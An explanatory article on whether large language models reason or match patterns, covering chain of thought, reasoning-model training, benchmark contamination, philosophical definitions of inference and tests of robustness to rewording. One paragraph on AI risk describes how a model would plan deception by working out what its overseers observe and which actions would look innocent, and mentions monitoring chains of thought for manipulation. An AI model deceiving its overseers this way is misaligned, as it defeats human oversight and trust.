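# Do large language models reason or match patterns, and what does the answer imply for AI risk?

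## How language models produce answers, and how the dispute arose

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which answer questions, write software and, since 2026, have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Researchers disagree about how a model gets from a question to a correct answer. Some think it draws inferences, much as a person does when working through a problem. Others think it reproduces patterns from its training text, and that its output resembles reasoning because much of that text records people's reasoning. Several of the best-known participants in the dispute hold views between these two.

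### From one token to the next

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recombines them by means of further numbers, called weights or parameters, and the last one yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One such run from input to next token is a *forward pass*. Software then picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 forward passes. In the terms of *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025), the model estimates the probability of a whole sequence, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

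$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Almost all large models today use a design called the transformer, in which each layer lets a token draw on information from the tokens before it. A given transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it applies the same depth of computation to the next word of a nursery rhyme as to the answer to a long multiplication.

The weights come from *pretraining*. Engineers run the network over a vast amount of text, much of it from the web, and after each batch they adjust the weights slightly to give the token that came next a higher probability. Nobody writes in any rules of grammar, arithmetic or logic, so if the finished network can add, it learned to because adding helped it predict text.

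McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, looked for effects of this training objective on tasks that seem unrelated to it. One task was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". A shift of 12 uses the same procedure but is less common. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains that the task was chosen because how often a shift occurs online has little to do with how hard it is, since people on internet forums use rot-13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. A system that simply applied the rule should do no better on rot-13 than on neighbouring shifts.

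### Writing the steps out

One remedy for the fixed depth of a forward pass is to let the model write down intermediate results and read them back. Text written this way before the answer is called a *chain of thought*. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) made the idea popular. In one example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and the model has to work out how many are left. When the prompt included a sample question with only its answer, the model replied 27. When the sample also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave 9. With just eight worked examples in the prompt, Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM beat the previous best score on a standard set of school mathematics problems.

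Extra computation can't be the whole explanation. Wei and colleagues also had models write a row of dots in place of the steps and, in a separate test, write the steps after the answer. Neither variant did noticeably better than asking for the answer alone. Both the content of the steps and their placement before the answer seemed to matter, though later experiments complicate this a good deal. Wei and colleagues declined to take a position on whether the network was actually "reasoning".

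A *reasoning model* is a language model with further training that makes it write a long chain of thought without any prompting trick. The method is mostly *reinforcement learning*: the model produces attempts, a program scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own version in some detail. As DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explained, its engineers took a pretrained model, gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and sampled 16 attempts at each. Simple rules awarded points for a correct final answer and for putting the working between the right tags. Nothing graded the working itself. The procedure then compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with those of the other attempts at the same problem:

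$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts earn one point and the rest earn none, the correct attempts get a value of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The update then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. Over 10,400 such steps, the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam. Its answers also grew longer and began to include passages of checking and backtracking, often starting with the word "wait".

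Both sides can explain this result. The trainers gave the model no worked solutions during this stage, so one can argue that it acquired a way of solving problems that they never demonstrated. But the pretraining text already contained many examples of people checking their own sums, and perhaps reinforcement learning only brought out the patterns that tend to end in correct answers.

### Inference, contamination and unfamiliar problems

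A *logical inference* is a step from premises to a conclusion that follows from their form. For example, if all whales are mammals and Moby is a whale, then Moby is a mammal. The conclusion depends only on how the sentences fit together, so it still follows when the nouns are nonsense. If all blickets are daxes and Tum is a blicket, then Tum is a dax. A language model could complete the whale version without using the premises, because countless texts mention that whales are mammals. The blicket version leaves no such fact to recall, but logic textbooks contain many sentences of the same form, so even a correct answer there doesn't settle whether the model reasoned or matched a pattern.

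Two features of the training data make test results hard to interpret. The first is *contamination*, the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training text. In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a test in which Horace He, then an undergraduate at Cornell, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 twenty programming problems. It solved all ten from before 2021, the year its pretraining data ended, and none of the ten from afterwards. The sample is small, and the newer problems may have been somewhat harder, but so large a drop strongly suggests that GPT-4 had memorised solutions to the older ones.

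Contamination is still a problem. Reddy (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, sampled 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and estimated that 13.8% of them were contaminated. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covers 20 such tests and reports more direct evidence. Some models fresh from pretraining reproduced complete test questions and their reference answers, neither of which appeared in their input. Excluding credit for those items lowered some models' scores substantially and changed the ranking. A high score on a public test is therefore weak evidence of inference unless someone has checked for leaks.

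The second difficulty is that a problem may be *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the training examples in some stated respect. The programming language Python counts the items of a list from zero. Wu and colleagues, whose experiment Mitchell recounts in the same essay, described to GPT-4 an invented language identical to Python except that it counts from one, and asked what short programs in it would print. A human programmer would adapt in a minute or so. GPT-4 was very accurate on real Python and much less accurate on the invented version, though its scores on altered tasks of this sort were often above chance. Wu and colleagues concluded that memorisation and reasoning lie on a continuum and can coexist in one model, which seems fairer than saying simply that models reason or that they match patterns.

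### From parrots to proofs

The sceptics' best-known phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". Much of their argument concerned meaning rather than logic. They wrote that text consists only of form, so a system trained only on text has no access to what the words are about. They also pointed out that models' scores on tests of understanding dropped once researchers removed accidental cues from the questions.

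Chain-of-thought prompting followed in 2022. Models gave better answers when they wrote out intermediate steps, which made the parrot description harder to apply. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives o1's average score on the 2024 AIME as 74%, against 12% for GPT-4o, the company's earlier model. McCoy's group tested o1 within weeks and reported in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) that it did substantially better than its predecessors on many of their tasks but showed the same qualitative traces of next-word prediction.

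Two sceptical papers drew wide attention in the summer of 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple distrusted the usual exams partly because they suspected contamination, since models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one while human contestants did better. They turned to puzzles whose size they could control, such as the Tower of Hanoi, and found that the accuracy of reasoning models fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) at Arizona State University trained models from scratch on simple operations on strings of letters, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. These models were perfect on combinations of operations from the training set but failed almost completely on new combinations. This control makes the experiment valuable, but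 networks trained only on letter strings may be a poor guide to models trained on most of the web.

That same July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for an unofficial gold medal. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the result a "moon landing moment", according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*.

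AI then produced results in research mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list the main events of 2026. In May AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős, in September OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of further results. In between, according to Gowers's *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), the company announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) titled his blog post *The stochastic parrots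 have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and later added a note explaining that the title was ironic.

Contamination in the ordinary sense can't explain a proof that no one had written before. The dispute is now largely about how much the model contributed to such a proof and how far its ability extends beyond mathematics.

### Who holds what

Mitchell, who works at the Santa Fe Institute, accepts that chains of thought improve accuracy. She adds in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, that the text may not reflect what goes on inside the model and that one can delete much of it without harm. She wants "the right answer for the right reason", so that people can trust models when no one can check the result. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University goes further, with the working hypothesis that models perform "approximate retrieval"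 from their training data, which is something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the chain of thought is a kind of mumbling that helps the model retrieve the right material. He doesn't deny that the models work, and told the magazine that "we are in wondrous times".

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that neural networks need help from *symbol manipulation*, meaning explicit operations on variables, as in algebra. He restates the case in *LLMs don’t do formal reasoning*. He called the Riemann result "truly, genuinely amazing", but in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) he gave much of the credit to Alpöge's months of guidance and to Lean, which is itself a symbolic system. He also doubted that the method would carry over to fields without mechanical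 checking. Bubeck holds the opposite view. He told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI's model was "reasoning like a human would" when it solved the Erdős problem, without Lean, and that the Apple results came from a training quirk in models now obsolete. If he is right about Lean, Marcus's explanation of the Riemann proof doesn't account for the earlier Erdős proof. Outsiders have little evidence for checking Bubeck's account, because OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought and keeps the raw text private.

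People concerned about AI risk follow this dispute because the behaviour they fear most, planned deception, appears to need inference. To hide an aim that its overseers would reject, a model would have to work out what they can observe, what they would do if they found out and which actions would look innocent to them, and then keep its story consistent in situations unlike any in its training text. If language models can't put such steps together, or can do so only in familiar situations, planned deception seems a remote danger, and ordinary errors and misplaced trust seem more urgent. That conclusion isn't certain, because training text is full of lies and plots that a model might copy without working anything out. OpenAI took the possibility of deception seriously enough in 2024 to mention that it might one day monitor o1's hidden chain of thought for signs of manipulating the user. After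 the Riemann proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything one can test, including AI research. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that people had named this result in advance as the "coal mine canary".

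## What would count as reasoning, and what as pattern matching

Sébastien Bubeck and Subbarao Kambhampati can look at the same AI-written proof and disagree about whether the model reasoned. Their disagreement is partly about facts, such as what happens inside the network, and partly about what the words mean. Some philosophers define reasoning by the answers a system gives, some by the process behind the answers, and some by whether the thinker recognises grounds for the conclusion. "Pattern matching" is just as ambiguous, so a model can count as reasoning in one sense and as matching patterns in another.

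### Answers, rules and grounds

The least demanding definitions are based on what a system can do. In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2025) says that a system reasons in a general way if it regularly draws reasonably good inferences across many of the fields in which people draw them, such as causation, other people's aims, logic and mathematics, and does so by more than memorisation. He asked GPT-4o what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. The model answered that it would roll towards the low side and might fall off. Rothschild contrasts this with an imaginary "fluent idiot", a program that writes good English but reasons poorly. When someone asks it why American states have different birds as mascots, it replies that birds build nests in many states. Some philosophers won't call anything reasoning unless the right mental states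 go with it, but Rothschild replies that they use the word in a different sense.

Other definitions concern the process. Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". Philosophers call this property *systematicity*, meaning that whoever can handle one combination of elements can handle others of the same form. The usual explanation is that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and that thinking operates on how the parts fit together. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, recount a dilemma that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn based on systematicity in 1988. Either a neural network fails to be systematic, or it succeeds by merely implementing a system of symbols and rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn meant this as a criticism of neural networks as a theory of the mind, but a language model that implemented such a system would still count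 as reasoning.

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum made the process definition more exact with the term *bare inferential transition*. The thoughts involved must have a sentence-like structure, a rule in the system's architecture must respond to that structure, and nothing else may cause the step. Applying a rule that produces "Q" from any two thoughts of the form "P" and "if P, then Q" would qualify. The step from "Paris" to "France" would not, because it depends on a stored link between the two ideas.

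Millière and Buckner describe the rule as a logical one that aims to preserve truth. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, read the definition more loosely, so that even a fallacious rule would count, such as one that concludes it rained because rain makes the ground wet and the ground is wet. They also stress that a system can have a rule and seldom follow it, as long as the rule would describe every relevant step if nothing interfered. A child who knows how to carry digits but makes mistakes in half her sums still has the rule. On this definition, a test score can't show by itself whether a model reasons.

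Paul Boghossian adds a normative requirement, the *taking condition*. To infer that the ground is wet from the fact that it rained, a person must take the rain to support the conclusion. This helps explain why people hold each other responsible for reasoning badly. If language models have no beliefs, they can't meet the condition, even if they can prove theorems. Critics object that the condition also excludes much unconscious human reasoning and probably all animal reasoning.

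Cameron Buckner denies that there is a sharp line between inference and association. Lions don't usually hunt giraffes, which kick, but lions in the Selous Game Reserve have learned that they can safely attack one stuck in a sandy riverbed. In Buckner's view, a lioness who recognises this kind of situation and attacks has made an inference, although she has applied no rule of logic. He thinks the simplest inferences are refined judgements of similarity. If he is right, evidence that a model works by similarity doesn't show that it fails to reason, and we have to ask how refined its judgements are.

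The process definition seems the most useful for predicting what a model will do, because a rule that works on form, unlike a stored answer, carries over to new subject matter. Whether the model also takes its premises to support its conclusion probably matters more for deciding whether anyone should hold it responsible.

### Four meanings of "pattern matching"

The crudest kind of pattern matching is a *lookup table*, a list of inputs with an output for each. A printed multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 gives the answer to 7 × 8 but not to 13 × 12. Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that a table can reproduce any finite function, so correct answers alone never prove that a system isn't using one. We can find out by asking for something the table can't contain.

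Yetman describes an experiment of this sort by Patel and Pavlick, who gave a GPT model sixty colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time. They then rotated the colour space, so that the codes went with different names but the distances and directions between colours stayed the same. The model had almost certainly not seen these pairings in training, yet it scored 36%. When they shuffled the names at random, it scored 13%. The scores are modest, but a stored list of colour codes wouldn't produce the difference between the rotated and shuffled results.

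A more serious suspicion is that models *interpolate*. Millière and Buckner use the word for predictions about inputs sufficiently similar to the training examples, and *extrapolation* for predictions where the training data offer little or no support. Sceptics think models interpolate well and extrapolate badly. But this distinction depends on how similarity is measured. A syllogism about blickets is very different from one about whales in vocabulary, but identical in logical form. If logical form is the measure, even a logician who applies a rule is interpolating. The claim that models only interpolate is very hard to test until someone states the measure.

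Kambhampati's hypothesis that language models do *approximate retrieval* is similarly hard to test. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) set out its original form before reasoning models existed. It contrasts a language model with a database, which returns stored records exactly. The model instead reconstructs a likely text word by word, so it mixes its sources, sometimes into something new and sometimes into something false. Kambhampati compares testing the hypothesis to asking the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it may have had to think, but someone who answers it well today has probably practised.

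Yetman gives a toy version of such a system, which translates English words into French by comparing pairs of letters. It has learned that "cat" is *chat* and "kitten" is *chaton*. "Kitty" was not among the words it learned, but it shares the pairs *ki*, *it* and *tt* with "kitten", so the system answers *chaton*, which is about right. It would also translate "kitchen" as *chaton*, since "kitchen" shares *ki*, *it* and *en* with "kitten". Retrieval by resemblance can therefore handle new inputs, and its mistakes show which resemblances it uses.

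Kambhampati has since extended the idea to reasoning models. He told Quanta Magazine that they mostly don't learn the algorithm for a task, but see enough examples of what the steps look like to imitate them. This would explain why they have improved so much in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result and reward it. His proposed test, obfuscation, replaces the meaningful names in a problem with arbitrary ones. A system that relies on familiar words should then fail, while one that uses only the logical structure should perform as well as before.

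Yetman argues that the groups into which an approximate retrieval system sorts its inputs are themselves learned representations, so retrieval is one way of processing information about the input, not an alternative to it. But a system that grouped problems purely by logical form and retrieved the matching type of conclusion would be hard to tell from one that applies rules. Unless Kambhampati limits how abstract the features used for retrieval may be, no experiment could count against his view. Obfuscation, which changes a problem's words but keeps its logical form, can at least test whether a model relies on the words.

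### An exact definition, with an example

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines pattern matching without relying on anyone's sense of what resembles what. Roughly, two fragments of input are interchangeable if they gave the same results whenever they appeared in the same context in the training data. Suppose a learner sees the first three of these lines and has to complete the fourth.

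| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| Ann, mother, birthplace | Leeds |
| Bob, aunt, birthplace | Leeds |
| Ann, mother, job | baker |
| Bob, aunt, job | ? |

Ann's mother and Bob's aunt are the same woman, Eve, but nobody tells the learner this. It sees only that "Ann, mother" and "Bob, aunt" led to the same output when followed by "birthplace". If it treats the two pairs as interchangeable, it can swap one for the other in the third line and answer "baker".

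In general, let $a$ and $a'$ be two fragments that can fill the same positions, $c$ the rest of the input and $f$ the correct answer. The fragments are *functionally equivalent* with strength $k$ if the training data contain both $(a,c)$ and $(a',c)$ for at least $k$ different contexts $c$, and in every such case

$$f(a,c)=f(a',c)$$

The *coverage* of the data is the set of inputs reachable from some training example through a chain of such substitutions. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalisation within the coverage.

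The example has only one shared context, so the substitution works for $k=1$ but not for $k=2$. One shared context is weak evidence for a substitution. Suppose Cara's mother was also born in Leeds but is a nurse, and the training data include only her birthplace. The learner would treat her as interchangeable with Eve and wrongly call her a baker. A higher $k$ makes such errors rarer but leaves more questions outside the coverage. If no training example connects Dan's uncle with anybody else, his job is outside the coverage for every $k$ unless it appears directly in the data.

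Chang and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on tasks of this shape, using 50 arbitrary tokens and random functions so that no other regularity could help. The models learned unseen combinations faster and more reliably when more shared contexts supported them. For combinations outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long training lasted.

The theory also predicts that the number of examples a pure pattern matcher needs grows roughly as $n^{c}$ for a vocabulary of $n$ tokens, where $c=2.5-0.5/k$ lies between 2 and 2.5. The measured exponent was 2.26, which means that doubling the vocabulary requires nearly five times as many examples. The exponent stayed about the same as models grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Training the models to write down the intermediate result (here, "Eve") reduced the data they needed, but only partly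 fixed another weakness, which appears when one element affects the answer both directly and through the intermediate result.

This is the most precise definition available, and it makes predictions that could have failed. But it applies only to inputs of fixed length with a single correct output, and computing the coverage requires the complete training data. Nobody can compute it for a model trained on trillions of words. Pattern matching and logic also aren't the only possibilities. Chang and colleagues mention learners that exploit a general property of an operation, such as the fact that the order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum, and learners that reuse one operation in several places. Ordinary language has many regularities of both kinds, which the experimenters removed on purpose. A chatbot that answers correctly beyond its coverage might therefore be doing something more general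 than pattern matching without having learned any rule of logic.

### The machine with every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by lookup table alone. In the version retold in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024), a very large team spends a very long time writing a sensible reply to anything a judge might say. The machine looks up the judge's words and prints the reply. It would pass for a person, yet most philosophers agree with Block that it wouldn't be intelligent. Block used *psychologism* to mean the doctrine that two systems could behave alike in all actual and possible circumstances and still differ in intelligence because of how they process information.

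The machine doesn't reason under any of the definitions above. It compares whole strings of words, so no rule responds to how the parts fit together. It doesn't take one thing to support another, and it makes no judgements of similarity, because it accepts only exact matches. Its answers are as good as anyone's, so it fails Rothschild's definition only because of his clause about memorisation. That clause concerns how the answers are produced, so even this definition isn't purely behavioural. The machine doesn't match patterns in Chang's sense either, because every possible input is already in its memory and it never has to generalise.

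*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, reveals that it lacks intelligence. If so, the example gives no reason to examine how a system works internally.

No real language model can be a complete table of this sort. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs exactly 100 tokens long is

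$$50{,}000^{100}=5^{100}\times10^{400}\approx10^{470}$$

A model with a trillion parameters has $10^{12}$ numbers in which to store everything it has learned, far too few to list even the sensible inputs it could receive. This doesn't rule out other kinds of pattern matching, since interpolation and approximate retrieval need much less memory. A model could also store many passages word for word and fall back on them when possible. Millière and Buckner therefore suggest treating Block's machine as a null hypothesis, which evidence has to rule out before anyone proposes a more exciting explanation.

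### Three arguments that models don't reason

Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang tried to settle the matter without experiments. Their *argument from rationality*, in the version that Gottlieb and colleagues discuss, has two premises:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.

Stoljar and Zhang argue that language models don't think, because thinkers are rational and language models aren't. By "rational" they mean that most of a thinker's inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if its starting beliefs entail or support its conclusion. To defend the first premise, they imagine a being whose beliefs never support its conclusions. They think it is better to say that this being isn't a thinker than to call it an outrageously irrational one. To defend the second, they argue that a model's starting beliefs could only be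 about statistical patterns among words, and that such beliefs don't support conclusions about the world.

Gottlieb and colleagues attack premise 1 by arguing that a bad inference is still an inference. A teacher who marks a pupil's inference as wrong doesn't conclude that the pupil made none. Since inferring is thinking, they argue, an irrational being thinks. This is surely right about ordinary mistakes, but it is less clear that it answers Stoljar and Zhang, who could say that a being whose conclusions never had any support wouldn't be inferring at all.

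Premise 2 looks weaker. Facts about words can be good evidence about the world. For example, if almost every reference book lists Paris as the capital of France, that is strong evidence that it is. The premise also comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the *redescription fallacy*, the mistake of concluding that, because engineers trained a network to predict words, predicting words is all it can do.

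Gottlieb and colleagues have an argument of their own, for the conclusion that models, if they think at all, only associate one thought with another:

1. If one can directly change a step between thoughts only by extinction or counterconditioning, and not by giving reasons, that step is probably associative.
2. One can directly change a language model's steps only by extinction or counterconditioning.

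*Extinction* weakens a link by repeatedly presenting one thing without the other, as when a bell rings many times and no food comes. *Counterconditioning* pairs a thing with something of opposite value, such as a punishment where there used to be a reward. Someone who has vomited after eating lutefisk may feel sick at the smell of it for years. Telling her that somebody had poisoned that plate won't stop the nausea, which suggests that the link is an association.

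The case for premise 2 goes through the ways of changing a model. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would always continue "sleep" with "furiously". Further training on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely appear together, would extinguish the link. Human raters countercondition a model when they give low marks to replies like "that's a stupid question". Engineers can also make a model's choice of words more random, but this doesn't target any particular step. The remaining way is conversation, in which people seem to give models reasons all the time. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, which conversation doesn't change, so conversation can't give the model a new belief to act on.

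This reply is doubtful even on their own terms. They count passing judgements as thoughts, as well as standing beliefs, and a model could hold a passing judgement in the numbers it computes while reading, without changing its weights. They also admit that learning from examples in a prompt doesn't look much like association. For example, given that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9. Premise 1 also has a problem, because a teaching method doesn't determine what the pupil learns. Rewarding a child for correct sums can teach the child a general method of addition, and millions of small corrections might do the same for a network. Finally, on Buckner's view, an associative step may still be an inference.

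The remaining argument starts from mathematics. A *Markov kernel* is a rule that assigns to each present state the probabilities of what comes next. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, observes that a language model fits this description. Its state is the text in its input window, and since both the vocabulary and the window are finite, there are finitely many states. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

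1. To reason is to think about something logically and systematically.
2. A language model is a Markov kernel that training has fitted to the statistics of a body of text.
3. Neither its architecture nor its training objective forces this kernel to respect logic.
4. So whatever logical consistency it shows reflects regularities in the data, and it doesn't reason.

Højer would rather speak of "inference" in the statistician's sense, meaning prediction from data. He proposes two ways of measuring how closely a model's output follows logic. Write $\kappa(\cdot\mid x)$ for the probabilities that the model assigns after reading $x$, and let $t$ be a change to the text that preserves its logic, such as a rewording. The model is approximately invariant if

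$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\kappa(\cdot\mid x),\,\kappa(\cdot\mid t(x))\big)\le\epsilon_T$$

for every such change. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outputs. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 to one wording and 0.7 to another, and otherwise "no", the distance is 0.2. The other measure takes premises $x$ from which a rule of logic yields $y$, and requires $\kappa(y\mid x)\ge 1-\delta_r$. A model that draws the correct conclusion with probability 0.95 has a $\delta_r$ of 0.05 for that case.

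Being a Markov kernel can't disqualify a language model from reasoning, because a theorem prover is a Markov process too. The prover runs on a computer with finite memory, so it has finitely many states, and its next state depends only on its present one, with every transition probability equal to 0 or 1. Yet it applies formal rules to the structure of sentences, and if anything reasons by the process definition, a theorem prover does.

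Højer could answer that programmers wrote the rules of logic into the prover, whereas a model has at best learned to approximate them. That difference is real, but the argument then depends entirely on premise 3, and a system can acquire a rule that nothing forced it to acquire. And if reasoning required a guarantee of validity, people wouldn't qualify either, since they are more likely to judge an argument valid when they believe its conclusion.

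In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) describe the general mistake of moving from "this is an X" to "this is just an X". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. They also warn against treating poor performance as proof that a capacity is missing, since people make many mistakes too. Millière and Buckner give the opposite caution in the second part of their 2024 introduction. A test that measures an ability in people relies on assumptions about how people solve it, so a model may pass it by quite different means. Højer's argument fails, but his two measures are still useful, and one can apply them without first deciding what counts as reasoning.

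### Six abilities to test separately

Much of the dispute becomes testable if reasoning is treated as several properties rather than one. At least six go by that name, and a system can have some without the others. A theorem prover combines steps flawlessly but cannot interpret a question in plain English, and a chess master may see the right move at once without being able to give the steps that led to it.

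- Invariance to wording: the answer stays the same when the names or the phrasing change and the logic doesn't. Højer's $\epsilon_T$ puts a number on it.
- Combination of steps: a model that can perform each of several steps can also perform them in sequence, including sequences absent from its training data. Systematicity implies this, and coverage predicts where a pure pattern matcher should fail.
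- Planning: the model chooses a series of actions that reaches a goal, allowing for the ways in which one action can spoil another. Kambhampati distinguishes this from general knowledge about plans. A sensible outline for a wedding isn't yet a plan that someone could carry out.
- Written steps that do real work: the chain of thought contributes to the answer through what it says, so changing a step should change the answer to match.
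- An internal procedure: the network contains a process that works in the same way on different subject matter, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's definition requires. To find one, researchers have to look inside the model.
- New solutions: the model solves problems for which nobody had written a solution. A lookup table can't do this. Approximate retrieval perhaps could, if the new solution lay close enough to old ones, so a result of this kind says more when someone has checked how close they were.

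## Whether answers survive a change of wording

If all blickets are daxes and Tum is a blicket, then Tum is a dax. The argument still holds if someone reverses the order of its premises, renames Tum or prints everything in capitals, so a system that works from the logical form of a problem should give the same answer to every version. To test this, researchers take problems that a model can solve, change surface details such as names or the order of premises, and see whether accuracy falls. The results can be hard to interpret because it is difficult to change only the surface details.

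### Reading a drop in accuracy

A drop in accuracy after rewording shows that something besides the logical structure influenced the answers, but it doesn't show what. If the original questions were in the training data, the model may have remembered some of the answers, in which case the lower score is closer to its real ability. The model may also have a sound procedure that it applies less reliably to odd-looking text. Or the new version may be harder, for people as well as for models.

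In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put typing errors into one in ten words of the problems in GSM8K, a widely used collection of about 8,500 school mathematics questions. Swapping two neighbouring characters cut the accuracy of one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 84.5% to 56.9%, while adding "um" and "you know" made almost no difference. Across four small models, the models failed 77% of the questions they had previously solved when the swap was in a number, and 33% otherwise. But a swap can turn 48 into 84, which leaves a readable problem with a different answer, so a model that solved the altered problem correctly would be marked wrong.

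Zhu and colleagues also found that putting the original tokens back restored full accuracy, and they concluded that the reasoning was intact and only the input was damaged. The result doesn't establish this, because a pure pattern matcher would also recover once it was given the original question again.

A score that stays stable when the wording changes doesn't establish that a model uses logic either. The model could answer every rewording because it was trained on many of them, or because it retrieves answers by matching sufficiently abstract features.

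### The school problems of GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates with slots for names and numbers, then filled each one in 50 ways. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the 5,000 variants than on the originals, and the team took this as a sign that the models' logical reasoning was limited.

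In a further test, researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but has no bearing on the answer. For example, a question about the price of eight notebooks might mention that two have blue covers. Adding one such clause cut accuracy by up to 65%, a figure from the original work as cited in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026). Someone who understands what a price is would ignore the covers, so this result is stronger evidence than the earlier one against the claim that the models reason.

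Two years later, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reexamined the first test. One of their concerns was chance. A score on only 100 questions is imprecise: for a model that gets 80% of such questions right in the long run, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}}=0.04$$

or four percentage points. A drop of three or four points may therefore mean nothing. That many models dropped together isn't as reassuring as it sounds either, since they all answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to contain easier numbers than the variants, every model would decline at once.

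Długosz and colleagues ran 20 of the models again and fitted a statistical model to each one's answers. In its fuller form, the probability $p$ of a correct answer depends on three things:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1V+\beta_2\gamma+u_q$$

Here $V$ is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, $u_q$ is the difficulty of the underlying question $q$, and $\gamma$ measures how large the numbers are. It is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in the text (the fitted version subtracts the average). A problem with the numbers 23, 20 and 6 has a $\gamma$ of about 3.4, and multiplying each by 10 raises it to 6.4.

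Without $\gamma$, the term for large numbers, 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant effect of the variants. That count is not corrected for running 20 tests, some of which would come out positive by chance. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although the Apple team had written that the range didn't increase significantly. With $\gamma$ in the equation, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

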